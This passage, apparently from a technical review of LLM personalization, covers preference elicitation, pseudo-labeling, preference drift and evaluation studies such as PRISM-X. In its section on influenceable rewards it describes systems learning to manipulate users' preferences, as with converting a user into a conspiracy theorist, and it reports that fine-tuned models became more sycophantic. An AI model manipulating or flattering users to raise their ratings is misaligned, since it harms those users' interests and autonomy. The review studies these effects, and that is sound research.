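FaST asks everyone the same questions, so the system can write the responses and score their features in advance. Thonet and colleagues point out that a user's answers can also stay on their device. Users choose from three or four responses, and a choice from four can carry up to 2 bits, compared with 1 bit for a choice between two. Besides using the style questionnaire described earlier, the researchers tested FaST on ten fantasy characters, who each chose one of three actions in a series of situations. With 20 weights, FaST predicted 69.4% of the choices, and a fine-tuned reward model predicted 63.9%. GPT-4o played all the characters, and the experiments don't compare the fixed questionnaire with adaptive questions.

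Adaptive questions help most when the right follow-up depends on an earlier answer. If Ruth never wants long answers, for example, asking her how to organize them is of little use. But choosing good questions matters more than adapting them. In 1956, Claude Shannon proved that feedback doesn't increase the capacity of a memoryless noisy channel. So over many answers, a well-designed fixed questionnaire can reveal as much per answer as an adaptive one, if there are questions that divide users in enough ways. With only ten answers, adapting may still help. VPL's result isn't evidence that it does, because its system chose the questions before the user had answered any.

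*Online LLM Personalization from Pairwise Preferences Across Users* (Puech, Salakhutdinov and Bertsimas, 2026) tests adaptive selection in a simulated tutoring service. Each student asks 24 questions, and each time the system shows answers in two of six teaching styles. The comparisons come from normal use, so students don't need to fill in a separate questionnaire, but an informative pair may include a poor answer. The researchers therefore measure regret, which is how far both displayed answers fall short of the best one available. They subtract the part that is unavoidable because every system has to show two different answers.

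The system can show a less promising pair of styles now if the student's choice is expected to improve later pairs. In tests with simulated students, this lookahead reduced regret by only 0.5% compared with always showing the two most promising styles, and the difference was not statistically significant. In the same tests, removing what the system had learned from earlier students about how people tend to differ raised regret by 29–31%.

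### Comparisons or a written description

Ruth could also describe what she likes. *Efficient Personalization of Generative User Interfaces* (Peng, Bigham and Wu, 2026) compared the two approaches with real people, for app screens that a language model creates on request. Twenty people first judged the same 600 pairs of screens, and on average any two of them agreed on 62% of the pairs.

The system treats a new user as a mixture of these 20 people. It starts with equal weights, asks the question with the highest expected information gain, and raises the weights of people likely to have given the same answer. To predict a choice between two new screens, it finds the 100 most similar pairs in the data and takes a weighted vote. If the system allows for some chance that each answer is a mistake, one wrong answer only shifts the weights, and later answers can shift them back.

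Eight answers can't identify the best match, because choosing among twenty equally likely people takes 4.3 bits of information and eight answers with 80% reliability provide at most 2.2. The system also records how strong each preference is, which could add information but could also make the matches worse. The share of "much better" answers ranged from 0.2% to 94% across participants, so the system may match Ruth with people who use the scale as she does rather than people who share her taste.

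In a test that treated each of the 20 people as the new user in turn, the system's accuracy was 61.1% with no answers from that user and 62.1% with eight. The best other method reached 59.8% with the same eight answers. So nearly all of the system's advantage came from the other people's judgements. Every method received answers to questions chosen by information gain, so the test doesn't show whether random questions would have worked as well.

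Twelve new participants then each wrote a description of their tastes, typically about 28 words, and made eight comparisons. For each of 20 requests, GPT-5.2 used the description to create 16 screens. Screens chosen by the comparison-based system won 60% of their matches, compared with 51% for screens that GPT-5.2 chose using the description and 41% for screens made without any information about the user.

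Peng and colleagues suggest that comparing options makes people settle trade-offs that they can leave open in a description. Some participants who said they liked minimal screens chose denser ones when the extra information made browsing easier. But the comparison-based system had also learned from 12,000 human judgements of similar screens, while GPT-5.2 had only the description. The study didn't test the same system with equal weights, so the eight personal answers may have contributed little to its lead.

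### What the effort buys

Eight comparisons of screens take two or three minutes, which seems reasonable if the answers remain useful. UserAlign asks for more and discards the answers after each prompt. Pădurean and colleagues tested it with 960 people, who made ten comparisons of dinner suggestions or 20 of images. The table shows how often the selected response beat the model's default answer when participants followed their own tastes:

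| Task | Comparisons | Random questions | UserAlign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dinner suggestions | 5 | 73% | 79% |
| Dinner suggestions | 10 | 77% | 86% |
| Images | 10 | 78% | 80% |
| Images | 20 | 79% | 82% |

A response picked at random from the pool won only 42–44% of the time, so answering questions clearly helped. Choosing the questions with UserAlign rather than at random helped less. The largest gap between the two methods was nine points, with a standard error of about five. When participants played an assigned character, UserAlign won 89–90% of the time after all the questions, and random questions won 78–82%. An assigned character probably makes answers more consistent, which suits a method that assumes the answers contain no mistakes.

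Even the gain over a random response may come partly from choosing a response that most people like. Many participants had also picked the final choice in earlier comparisons. For one-sentence dinner suggestions, the comparisons are hard to justify. Ten comparisons can mean reading 20 suggestions, so Ruth might as well read the whole list and pick one.

For tastes that carry over to new prompts, the only gain from real people's answers is the one point in Peng and colleagues' test. VPL's halved number of questions, FaST's accuracy and Puech and colleagues' results all come from simulated users.

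### Labeling responses without asking

If answers are hard to get, a system could try to learn from responses that nobody has judged. *PerSPL* (Xu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) takes a large pool of such responses and predicts which ones each user would like. These predictions are called pseudo-labels.

Each response in the pool stands alone, so the model has to judge it by its score. Bradley–Terry scores don't allow this, because only the gap between two responses to the same prompt matters. A model might score the chosen and rejected responses 101 and 100 on one prompt and 1 and 0 on another. It ranks both pairs correctly, but the second chosen response scores far below the first rejected one. PerSPL therefore adds a penalty to the loss for each real comparison:

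$$\lambda\left(\frac{r^+ + r^-}{2}\right)^2$$

This pulls the average score of each pair towards zero. In the example, full centering would turn both pairs into 0.5 and −0.5.

PerSPL first trains on the real comparisons alone, with a model like LoRe's. For each user, it then fits a rising curve that converts a response's score into the chance that the user would choose it. It labels a response "liked" if this chance is above, say, 80%, and "disliked" if it is below 20%, and skips the rest. Finally, it trains a fresh model on the real comparisons and these pseudo-labels together, and repeats the process. For a new user, it fits only that user's weights, as LoRe does.

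The table shows how many percentage points the pseudo-labels added to held-out accuracy. HelpSteer2's users are simulated, with random weights on five qualities that human raters scored.

| Data | Seen users | New users |
|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer2, less diverse users | +0.7 | +0.2 |
| HelpSteer2, more diverse users | +0.5 | +0.4 |
| Reddit TL;DR, 100 comparisons per seen user | +1.3 | +0.6 |
| Reddit TL;DR, 150 comparisons per seen user | +1.8 | 0.0 |

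For new users, only the gain of 0.6 points was clearly above zero across repeated runs. PerSPL did better on Chatbot Arena, where it predicted 81.0% of new users' choices from 12 comparisons each, compared with 78.4% for LoRe. But the researchers did not report the separate effect of pseudo-labels on this dataset. Every run also used the same 38 users and 571 test comparisons, so PerSPL's lead may partly reflect those particular users.

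Pseudo-labels can also reinforce the model's mistakes, because the pool contains no information about what Ruth thinks. Suppose she chose shorter responses because they were plainer, but the model learned to favour short ones. It will label short responses "liked" even when they are full of jargon, and the next model will learn from those labels. Xu and colleagues limit this by keeping the real comparisons in every round and fitting the curve only to them. But the model has already trained on those comparisons, so the curve is likely to be overconfident. If the highest-scoring response in Ruth's comparisons is one she chose, the curve gives every response with a higher score a 100% chance of being liked, however few comparisons she has made.

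Without the centering penalty, pseudo-labels lowered accuracy for seen users by 2.9 to 6.5 points. Their effect also depends on which language models wrote the pool. In a test on PersonalLLM with a flip rate of 0.2, pseudo-labels raised accuracy for new simulated users from 82.7% to 84.8% when the same models had written the pool and the labeled responses. When other models had written the pool, accuracy was 82.5%, which was no improvement.

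## Preferences that change over time

Well-chosen questions lose their value if Ruth's tastes change after she answers them. Suppose her ten comparisons of recipes were spread over two months, and she picked the shorter recipe in the first eight and the longer one in the last two. There are at least four possible explanations:

| Explanation | What happened | Next pick on a workday | Next pick at a weekend |
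|---|---|---|---|
| Lasting change | She now prefers detailed recipes | Longer | Longer |
| Context | She cooks in a hurry on workdays and for fun at weekends, when she made the last two comparisons | Shorter | Longer |
| Random inconsistency | Her taste is the same, and she happened to pick the longer recipe twice | Shorter | Shorter |
| Influence | The system had started to write longer recipes, and she got used to them | Longer | Longer |

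Suppose the only possible explanations for Ruth's picks are lasting change and random inconsistency. Suppose also that she follows her current taste 80% of the time, and that there is a 10% chance her taste reversed at some point in the record, with every point equally likely. After the two longer picks, the probability of a reversal is only 24%. A third longer pick in a row would raise it to 54%, and a fourth to 81%.

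Those extra answers wouldn't rule out context if she gave them all at weekends, so the system needs comparisons from workdays too. If context is the explanation, the model needs a feature for it. Forgetting old answers would make predictions worse, because the system would lose what it had learned about her workday taste every weekend and have to relearn it on Monday.

The system's influence and lasting change predict the same answers from Ruth, so her comparisons can't distinguish them, however many she makes. Telling them apart requires an estimate of what she would have preferred if the system had behaved differently, which could come from an experiment that randomly varies recipe length across users.

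### How much to forget

If tastes do drift, old answers mislead, but dropping them leaves fewer answers to average out the noise. Suppose Ruth's weight on shortness takes a random step with variance q after each comparison, and the system averages her last n answers. As before, noise contributes an error of about 4/n. The step she took j comparisons ago is missing from the n − j answers that came before it, so it adds an error of (n − j)/n times its size. Summing the variances gives

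$$q\sum_{j=1}^{n-1}\left(\frac{n-j}{n}\right)^2 \approx \frac{qn}{3}$$

The total error is therefore about

$$\frac{4}{n} + \frac{qn}{3}$$

Setting the derivative to zero gives a best window of n = √(12/q). At q = 0.01 this is about 35 answers, with an error of 0.23. The error is 0.43 with a window of 10 and 0.37 with a window of 100.

This drift is fast enough that after 25 comparisons, Ruth's taste would typically have moved as far as the typical gap between a user and the average in the earlier shrinkage example. Even with the best window, estimating her taste from her own answers is hardly more accurate than treating her as an average user, which had an error of 0.25. With only ten answers, dropping any of them helps only if q is above 0.12.

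Drift probably depends on time more than on the number of comparisons. The table assumes that Ruth's weight drifts with a variance of 0.05 per month:

| Answers per month | q per comparison | Best window | Time covered | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 15 answers | 15 months | 0.52 |
| 5 | 0.01 | 35 answers | 7 months | 0.23 |
| 50 | 0.001 | 110 answers | 2 months | 0.07 |

When a person rarely answers, the system has to draw on answers from a longer period, which makes it slow to adapt to sudden changes. If Ruth gives five answers a month and her preference about length reverses when she changes jobs, a system that uses her last 35 answers will keep choosing the wrong length for about three and a half months.

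For a sudden change, a system with k answers from before it and m from after it should discard the old ones only if the change in her weight, J, satisfies

$$J^2 > 4\left(\frac{1}{k} + \frac{1}{m}\right)$$

The right-hand side is the variance of an estimate of the change. With ten old answers and five new ones, the old answers do more harm than good only if J exceeds 1.1, about twice the standard deviation between users. This assumes that the system knows when the change happened.

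Discounting counts each answer γ times as much as the next newer one, so older answers fade gradually instead of being cut off sharply. The error is about 2(1 − γ) + q/(2(1 − γ)), which is lowest at γ = 1 − √q/2. At q = 0.01, this gives γ = 0.95 and an error of 0.20, slightly lower than with the best window.

If Ruth's preferences don't change, both methods eventually do worse than a simple average. With these settings, their errors never fall below about 0.1, however long she uses the system, while an average of 100 answers has an error of 0.04.

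### Discounting in DPO

An early method for language models came from Son, Bankes and colleagues (2024), in *Right Now, Wrong Then*. Non-stationary DPO (NS-DPO) multiplies each comparison's DPO loss by a discount:

$$\sum_i \gamma^{\,T-t_i-1}\log\left(1+e^{-h_i}\right)$$

where tᵢ is the time of comparison i, T is the present, and hᵢ is the chosen response's scaled log-ratio minus the rejected one's. With γ = 0.95, a comparison from 50 steps ago counts 8% as much as one from the latest step.

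The NS-DPO experiments simulated drift over 100 time steps by relabeling existing datasets. In one test, the labels switched abruptly from one reward model to another. In a second, they moved gradually from rewarding helpfulness to rewarding safety, and in a third from American survey opinions to German, Japanese or Brazilian ones. NS-DPO beat ordinary DPO by up to 20 percentage points when an abrupt change came late and affected most pairs, and by around 10 points when the change was gradual. Adding the time step to the prompt instead hardly helped.

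In a smaller synthetic test, a sliding window was eventually about as accurate as discounting, provided it included only feedback from after the change had ended. Discounting was less sensitive to its setting, with accuracy above 80% for any γ from 0.5 to 0.97.

NS-DPO also matched ordinary DPO when preferences didn't change, but this result may not hold for a single user, who provides much less data. Son and colleagues trained on 10,000 pooled comparisons, about 100 per time step. Discounting by a factor of 0.95 per step leaves as much information as 3,900 equally weighted comparisons, which is still plenty. A single user who made one comparison per step would be left with the equivalent of 39.

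### PEARL's selective forgetting

Discounting old feedback also weakens what was learned about tastes that haven't changed. For example, someone who starts to want detailed answers instead of concise ones still wants them to be accurate. *PEARL* (Gangadharaiah and Narayanaswamy, 2026) therefore aims to discard only outdated preferences.

For each prompt, their system picks one of four responses and learns the user's rating of that response only. A small network turns the user and the response into a vector of features, g, and predicts the rating. Like PReF, the system keeps a matrix A that sums up which features past responses have covered, and it measures its uncertainty as

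$$\sigma = \sqrt{g^\top A^{-1} g}$$

It picks the response for which the predicted rating plus 4εσ is highest, where ε is a running average of its recent prediction errors for that user. It therefore takes more risks with users whose ratings it predicts badly.

Each rating normally makes the system more certain about similar responses. But if the latest error is larger than ε, PEARL adds some uncertainty back:

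$$A^{-1} \leftarrow A^{-1} + \eta\,(r-\hat r)^2\, g g^\top$$

where r is the actual rating, r̂ is the predicted one and η is 0.01. A cap stops the uncertainty from rising above its level before any data. This step deletes nothing. It only makes the system more willing to try responses like the one it misjudged, and the network relearns the user's taste from the most recent 2,000 ratings across all users.

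To simulate drift, the researchers trained the network on PRISM and then inverted all the ratings of some users, so that their favorite responses became their least favorite. The table shows the average rating of the chosen responses, on a scale from 0 to 1, after ten passes through the data:

| Share of users inverted | PEARL | PEARL without added uncertainty | Always picks the highest prediction | Never updated | Random choice |
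|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.681 | – | 0.684 | 0.664 | 0.554 |
| 25% | 0.651 | 0.649 | 0.631 | 0.604 | 0.548 |
| 50% | 0.641 | 0.616 | 0.601 | 0.541 | 0.542 |
| 75% | 0.667 | 0.640 | 0.621 | 0.480 | 0.537 |

Continuing to learn made the largest difference. PEARL added another four points when half of the users changed their preferences. When no users did, it reduced performance by 0.3 points, which could be chance.

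However, the experiment doesn't test the situation that motivates PEARL, in which some of a user's tastes change and others stay the same. Inverting all of a user's ratings reverses every taste at once, including any taste for accuracy, so no valid knowledge is left to protect. The selective step might also work less well than intended when only one taste changes. If PEARL mispredicts the user's rating of a response that is both short and formal, its uncertainty about both tastes increases, even if only the taste for length has changed.

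The repeated passes also favor exploration. Each user had only about three prompts, which were repeated in every pass, so the system could try a different response each time and memorize its fixed rating. Real users rarely see the same four responses ten times, and they don't always rate them the same way. After the first pass, always picking the response with the highest prediction was 1.3 points better than PEARL with 25% of users inverted and about equal with 50%. PEARL was better only with 75% inverted, by 4.7 points.

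When the inversion happened gradually over three passes, PEARL finished 3.6 points ahead of always picking the highest prediction. Almost all of this lead came from exploring more for users with large errors, and the added uncertainty contributed only 0.2 points.

PEARL also beat uniform forgetting when half of the users were inverted. Discounting scored 0.581 or 0.614, depending on its rate, and sliding windows scored at most 0.560. But the largest window seems to have held 1,000 interactions across all users, less than one per user. A window chosen for each user, as in the calculation above, might do much better.

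### Updating after every rating

Roy, Capponi and Goyal (2026), in *PREFER*, update a user's profile after every rating instead of refitting it. Their system summarizes product reviews. It divides a user's interest among ten topics found in the reviews, in shares that add up to one, and picks review sentences that match. After the user rates a summary, it multiplies each topic's share by

$$e^{\eta\,(f-b)\,z_k}$$

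and rescales the shares to sum to one. Here f is the rating, b is the user's recent average rating, and zₖ is the proportion of the selected evidence about topic k. For example, suppose a user's interest is 60% in durability and 40% in price, and a summary that is 80% about price gets a rating 0.3 above average. With η = 1, the share for price rises to 44%.

In a simulation, a user's interest moved steadily from one topic to another, and the system's profile of the user lagged behind. The profile recovered better when the system added randomness to its choice of summary sentences, because a system that keeps summarizing the old topic gets little feedback about the new one.

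The update rule probably contributes to the lag. Because it multiplies the shares, the effects of past ratings add up on a logarithmic scale and never fade. The step size η also shrinks over time, so a new rating counts for less than an old one. New ratings therefore have to outweigh the old ones before the profile changes direction. A minimum share for every topic helps a little, because it keeps interests from shrinking to zero.

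For simulated users whose preferences didn't change, updating the profile raised a normalized measure of how well the evidence matched their interests from 0.10 to 0.40. The comparison was with a profile that never learned, so it doesn't measure how much allowing for drift worsens the match when preferences are stable. The gains were smaller, from 0.002 to 0.022 on a scale from 0 to 1, when the ratings came from a model other than the one the system used to represent tastes.

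Roy and colleagues also ran a study with 61 people, who preferred summaries written for a given viewing scenario to generic ones in 70% of comparisons. The participants judged finished summaries for assigned scenarios, so the study did not test adaptation to changing preferences.

### When the system causes the change

These methods try to track a person's preferences as they change. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) shows how training can also reward a system for changing the preferences it learns from.

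In one example, a system can show conspiracy theories to Bob, who doesn't want them. He values the first one at −100, but seeing it turns him into a conspiracy theorist who values each later one at +100. From the third step on, his total rating is higher than if the system had left him alone. A system trained to maximize his ratings as he gives them will therefore learn to convert him, even though nobody designed it to manipulate anyone.

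Judging everything by Bob's initial preferences would protect him here, but if he started out as a conspiracy theorist, the system would keep him one and try to win him back if he lost interest. The researchers call this lock-in. Initial preferences also don't always prevent unwanted influence. Derek, for example, dreams of being a poet but would hate the life. A system that follows his initial ambition will push him into that life and keep him there.

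Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives, which differ mainly in whose judgement counts:

| Objective | What the system maximizes | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Each moment, as judged by the user's preferences at that moment | Rewards making people easier to please |
| Final reward | Everything, as judged by the user's preferences at the end | Ignores objections from earlier selves |
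| Initial reward | Everything, as judged by the user's preferences at the start | Lock-in |
| Natural shifts reward | Everything, as judged by the preferences the user would have had without the system | Can't help people improve on those preferences |
| Constrained real-time reward | Real-time reward, without altering how preferences would have developed | May leave the system little to do |
| Myopic reward | The next step only | Still rewards influence that pays off at once |
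| Privileged reward | Everything, as judged by one chosen set of preferences | Somebody has to choose the right set |
| ParetoUD | An outcome no worse than inaction under every preference the user could come to have, with no room to improve one without hurting another | Often permits only inaction |

Planning over a shorter period doesn't reliably help. It removes the incentive to convert Bob, because the benefits of converting him take time to appear. But it can encourage clickbait, because the plan includes the immediate gain in attention but not the later loss of trust.

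The argument is about incentives in small invented examples, and it doesn't show how often real systems shift tastes. It also assumes that we know how the user's preferences would develop if the system did nothing. Better data wouldn't settle which influence is acceptable, because the numbers in Bob's example would apply equally well to a system that was teaching him to enjoy opera.

The choice of a window raises the same question. In another of the researchers' examples, Alice asks her assistant to refuse any future requests for unhealthy food, and later tells it to ignore this and order fast food. Discounting favors her later request only because it is newer. That is right if she has changed her mind, but wrong if she made the first request to guard against moments like this.

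### How little is known about real people

All the tests of drift above use simulated changes. The value q = 0.01 was only an example, because nobody seems to have estimated how fast one person's taste in chatbot responses drifts. *Long-term Measurements* (2026) points out that people's goals can change over months, while most methods for language models assume fixed preferences. *Towards Natural Personalization* (2026), a benchmark for following preferences over long interactions, leaves changing preferences and a long-term study with people to future work.

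In the longest follow-up, which covers two years, Kirk and colleagues found that 92% of returning PRISM participants agreed that their 2023 description of their preferences still applied. But this result concerns what people say they want, and someone's preferred answer length could easily change while their general wish for clear and honest answers stayed the same.

*Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (Gebreegziabher, Chen et al., 2026) reports a two-week study in which a browser extension asked people to rate the same chatbot conversation twice, once right after it ended and again after a related event, such as a booking confirmation for a trip they had discussed. Eight participants had 182 conversations and re-rated 71 of them. Trust mostly fell, and the change was larger than chance would easily explain (p = 0.045). Participants said their trust changed because they had checked the answers or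 looked at their options again. This is weak evidence, since only eight people took part and they rated six qualities. The study also suggests another reason a person's answers may conflict. Ruth might stop liking a recipe after cooking it, even though what she wants from recipes hasn't changed.

Ratings can also rise through use alone. *Tailored to you* (2026) followed people over several sessions with personalized and other chatbots, and in every condition they came to see the chatbot as more competent and useful and felt closer to it. In a system that learns from ratings, this could look like an improvement in the responses. Asking people to compare two responses avoids the problem if familiarity raises the appeal of both equally.

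Researchers could measure drift directly, without much difficulty, by repeating some comparisons after a week and others after six months. Random inconsistency should lower agreement with the original answers about equally at both intervals, apart from the effect of remembering those answers, while drift should lower it more after six months. If agreement were 80% after a week and 70% after six months, about 300 repeated comparisons at each interval would usually be enough to detect the difference, or somewhat more if they came from only a few people.

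## Whether individual feedback improves predictions for real people

Even if Ruth's tastes stay the same, she may like a model trained on her comparisons for reasons unrelated to her feedback. Suppose a company fine-tunes a chatbot on feedback from thousands of users, adds a few parameters fitted to Ruth, and finds that she prefers the result to the original chatbot. She might like it just as much without those parameters, because the fine-tuning had already fitted it to what most people like.

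### What to compare a personal model with

Two substitutions help separate these explanations. Replacing Ruth's parameters with the shared model's shows whether her feedback improved the predictions, and replacing them with another user's shows whether they contain information specific to her.

The results can differ. In the earlier shrinkage example, one taste varies between users with a variance of 0.25, and ten comparisons estimate it with a noise variance of 0.40. The table gives the expected squared error in estimating Ruth's taste:

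| Estimate used for Ruth | No shrinkage | Best shrinkage |
|---|---|---|
| Her own | 0.40 | 0.15 |
| The average user's | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Another user's | 0.90 | 0.35 |

Without shrinkage, Ruth's own estimate is far better than another user's, but treating her as average is better still, so a system can learn something real about her that isn't worth using. With the best shrinkage, her estimate improves on another user's by exactly twice as much as it improves on the average. A paper that reports only the comparison with another user's estimate therefore makes personalization look more valuable than it is.

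Swapping text histories brings a further problem, because another user's history usually covers other topics. Romanova, Kiselev and colleagues (2026), in *Not Your Diary, Just Your Topic*, measured this on a task where a model sorts news articles into 15 categories after processing six of the user's earlier articles:

| History given to the model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| The user's own | 79.4% |
| A similar user's | 75.8% |
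| A random user's | 69.2% |
| None, same model | 74.5% |
| None, separate model trained without histories | 77.1% |

The user's own history seems to improve predictions by 10.1 points over a random user's history, 4.8 points over no history, and 2.3 points over a model trained to work without one. Most of the 10.1-point gap reflects subject matter, since the gap was still 8.7 points when the histories contained only the six category labels and no article text. For users who were absent from training, the advantage of their own history over a similar user's was 0.65 points, with a 95% interval from −1.1 to 2.2.

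A user's history can also help simply by showing the model how to do the task. *Less Is Personal* (2026) therefore counts a user's records as personal only to the extent that they help more than matching records from other people. The presence of a profile also has an effect, even when its contents are scrambled. In *UXBench Pro* (2026), an evaluator without the user's profile preferred the response written without it 62.5% of the time. Giving the evaluator the true profile lowered this to 54.8%, and a scrambled profile produced 43% of that drop.

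*Rethinking Personalized Generation* (2026) applied the swap to several methods covered earlier, including PAL, VPL, PReF and LoRe. Each method picked the best of 64 candidate texts for a user. Giving it another user's fitted parameters changed the ROUGE-L score of its picks by at most 0.0008 on a scale from 0 to 1. ROUGE-L measures how closely the wording matches a reference text, so it may miss differences a reader would notice.

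### PRISM-X

Kirk and colleagues compared a personal model with a shared one by asking the people who had supplied the data. Two years after the original PRISM study, 530 participants from 52 countries returned to talk to four models without knowing which was which:

- the base model, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct
- a pooled model, which was the base model after DPO on all PRISM participants' preferences
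- an individual model, trained on the same data with P-DPO, which gave each participant their own ten artificial tokens
- a prompted model, which was an untuned Llama model with a description of the participant in its prompt

Each participant completed four rounds, one each on a topic of their choice, their values, a controversial subject and their emotional wellbeing. In each round they typed one prompt, saw all four responses and picked a favorite. They then talked to all four models for at least two minutes, ranked them, rated them from 0 to 100, and stated the most they would pay for a weekly subscription, up to $10.

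| Model | First response chosen | Rating, compared with base | Weekly price, compared with base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual | 31.8% | +5.78 | +$0.43 |
| Pooled | 28.5% | +4.33 | +$0.33 |
| Base | 22.0% | – | – |
| Prompted | 17.7% | −3.61 | −$0.22 |

Most of the improvement came from other people's feedback. The pooled model achieved three-quarters of the individual model's rating gain and two-thirds of its lead in first choices. The rating gap of 1.46 points between the two models was statistically significant after correction for multiple tests (p = 0.035). The gap in first choices narrowly missed significance (p = 0.054), and the gap in final rankings was consistent with chance (p = 0.31). The individual model got about 53% of the first choices that went to either of these two models. A direct comparison would need around 2,500 choices to reliably detect a preference that small.

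Even the 1.46 points may not all come from individual feedback, because P-DPO also trains generic tokens, which DPO does not. Having participants also talk to the same P-DPO model with generic tokens, or with another participant's, would have isolated the effect of their own feedback. Participants' impressions can't replace this control, because they judged the pooled model more personalized than the prompted one, although only the prompted one had any information about them.

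The pooled model may also have personalized its answers without any user information. Kirk and colleagues point out that people with different tastes tend to ask different questions, so a model can learn from the prompt alone what kind of answer the user is likely to want. This would have narrowed the gap if participants returned to the same subjects after two years.

### Longer and more flattering answers

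Length explains much of the fine-tuned models' advantage over the base model. First responses averaged 355 characters for both fine-tuned models, 306 for the base model and 262 for the prompted model. Each additional 100 characters multiplied the odds of a response being chosen by 1.57. At that rate, the fine-tuned models' 49 extra characters would raise their odds by about 25% over the base model. The actual increase was 31% for the pooled model and 46% for the individual one. The prompted model's shorter responses would lower its odds by 18%, and the actual decrease was 20%.

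When Kirk and colleagues adjusted for length, the pooled model's advantage shrank sharply, but the individual model kept a significant lead over the base model. They take this as a sign that individual tuning does more than lengthen responses, which is reasonable because the two fine-tuned models wrote equally long first responses on average. But comparing the individual model with the base model does not isolate what it learned about individuals.

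Fine-tuning also changed how the models responded. GPT-5.4 scored the conversations from 1 to 10 on several qualities, and the fine-tuned models scored higher than the other two by 0.50 points for sycophancy (flattery and excessive agreement), 0.63 for acting like a friend, and 0.46 for specific rather than generic content. With length held constant, participants' ratings rose by 2.25 points for each point of sycophancy, 1.11 for friendliness and 4.88 for specificity. Multiplying the score differences by these figures suggests that specificity added about 2.2 rating points, sycophancy 1.1 and friendliness 0.7. These are correlations, but they suggest that a large part of the improvement came from qualities that participants generally rate highly, which a model can learn without information about the individual user.

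Outdated feedback might also have made the individual model less accurate. Between the studies, the share of participants who used language models daily rose from 5% to 32%, but their stated preferences changed little. Only 47% edited their 2023 descriptions, and most edits were small. The only preference that became significantly more common was for personalized guidance, which rose from 42% to 50% of participants. The tastes behind their ratings could still have changed more than their descriptions did, because Chen and colleagues found that PRISM participants' relative priorities over seven attributes, such as factuality and creativity, did not predict how much weight they gave to length.

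### How simulated participants compared

Kirk and colleagues then repeated the experiment with GPT-4o playing each participant, based on their demographics, values and stated preferences. GPT-4o either ranked the participant's real conversations or held its own conversations with the four models and ranked those. The table shows how well each ranking matched the participant's. The last column gives the share of model pairs that both rankings put in the same order, calculated from the paper's rank correlations assuming no ties.

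| Source of the ranking | Same favorite | Same order within a pair |
|---|---|---|
| The participant's own ratings | 68.8% | 79% |
| GPT-4o, participant's conversations | 40.1% | 61% |
| GPT-4o, its own conversations | 32.3% | 56% |
| Chance | 25% | 50% |

GPT-4o fell far short of the human baseline, though that baseline compares ratings and rankings from the same sitting, so it isn't the noise ceiling described earlier. After its own conversations, GPT-4o may have done no better than a constant guess. The reported odds imply that participants ranked the individual model first about a third of the time, so always naming that model would have found the favorite about as often as GPT-4o did.

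GPT-4o was much better at predicting averages. Its estimates of the four models' overall popularity correlated with the human results at 0.98 or higher. But when judging the real conversations, it ranked the pooled model above the individual one. A simulation can therefore correctly show that fine-tuning helps and still mislead about personalization, where the real difference is small.

Some of the errors came from the order of the models. After its own conversations, GPT-4o ranked the first model best 45% of the time and the last one 7%, while participants chose the model in each position between 23% and 29% of the time. Real participants wrote short, informal messages and brought up abortion or recent news. Simulated participants wrote polished messages about subjects such as universal basic income and resembled each other much more.

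The simulated users also changed how the models behaved. In real conversations, a more flattering user made the model more flattering on the next turn, and vice versa. When GPT-4o played the user, more flattery from it made the model slightly less flattering. These results apply to GPT-4o with a written profile, and simulators trained on human behavior may do better. But many of the gains in earlier sections rely on even simpler simulated users, such as fixed scoring rules.

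### Removing the personal part of a reward model

Eldagla and colleagues made both substitutions on real people's choices. Their method, Reward Basis Decomposition (RBD), resembles LoRe but allows negative weights and splits each user's weights into two parts:

$$r_u(x,y) = e(x,y)^\top V(\bar w + \delta_u)$$

Here w̄ holds the weights that everyone shares, and δᵤ is user u's deviation from them. Separate penalties limit the size of each part. Setting δᵤ to zero turns the model into a shared one without retraining.

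For the Community Alignment users in the LoRe test described earlier, RBD correctly predicted about 67% of held-out choices, 3.0 points more than the pretrained reward model it started from. Setting every δᵤ to zero changed the accuracy by less than 0.1 points, so a paper that reported only the 3.0-point gain could have wrongly credited it to personalization. Removing the personal part after training exaggerated its value in the news experiment, but even this test showed no benefit here. The 37 users with at least 250 comparisons didn't benefit from the personal part either. On both Community Alignment and PRISM, a user's own weights predicted that user's choices no better than a randomly chosen user's weights did.

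The researchers also fitted δᵤ for 60 new users while keeping everything else fixed. For these users, the shared model scored 66.6% and the pretrained model 63.8%.

| Comparisons per new user | Accuracy with personal weights | Change from shared model |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 65.4% | −1.2 ± 1.3 points |
| 10 | 65.5% | −1.1 ± 1.0 points |
| 25 | 66.3% | −0.3 ± 0.4 points |
| 50 | 66.1% | −0.5 ± 0.3 points |

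The ranges show the spread across three runs. The loss at five comparisons is about as large as its spread, so it is only weak evidence that adapting does harm, though the change was negative at every size. With the right amount of shrinkage, personal weights should on average do no worse than the shared ones, so the penalty on δᵤ may have been too weak for so little data.

### What the null result leaves open

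A method may fail to find individual tastes even when they exist. To test for this, Eldagla and colleagues planted artificial preferences in the PRISM data. They took one direction in the space of response embeddings, removed any existing preference along it, and made one group of users favor it and another group oppose it. With 15 comparisons per user, personal weights predicted 88% of choices, while shared weights predicted 57%. Without the planted preference, personal weights predicted 54%, below the 57% for shared weights.

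PRISM therefore has enough comparisons per person to reveal strong, consistent tastes that divide users into groups with opposite preferences. The results make it unlikely that such tastes are widespread in the real data, at least along directions these embeddings capture. But the weakest planted preference was half as large as the typical difference between two responses, so the experiment doesn't show whether the method could detect weaker ones.

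Weak tastes can easily go unnoticed because accuracy is an insensitive measure. Knowing Ruth's taste improves accuracy only when it reverses the shared model's prediction. Suppose personal taste shifts the reward gap between two responses by a random amount with a standard deviation of 0.5, the spread assumed earlier. Even perfect knowledge of that taste would add little unless the responses were about equally good by general standards:

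| Shared reward gap | Accuracy gained from knowing the user's taste exactly |
|---|---|
| 0 | 9.6 points |
| 0.5 | 2.0 points |
| 1 | 0.2 points |

Tastes like these do seem to exist in PRISM. Chen and colleagues found stable differences in how much weight participants gave several concrete features, especially length. But with a median of six conversations per person, they could estimate those weights only poorly. The most useful personal information raised accuracy on held-out choices by 0.13 points, while a stronger pooled model raised it by 1.11.

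RBD could also miss tastes that depend on context. If Ruth wants short recipes but detailed tax advice, the two preferences cancel in a single weight on length, and δᵤ may be close to zero even though her choices are predictable. A nonlinear taste, such as an ideal length of 80 words, causes a similar problem. Zhang and colleagues showed that PRISM's responses often don't differ enough to reveal people's values, which could explain a null result on PRISM. That explanation is less plausible for Community Alignment, which they designed to solve this problem.

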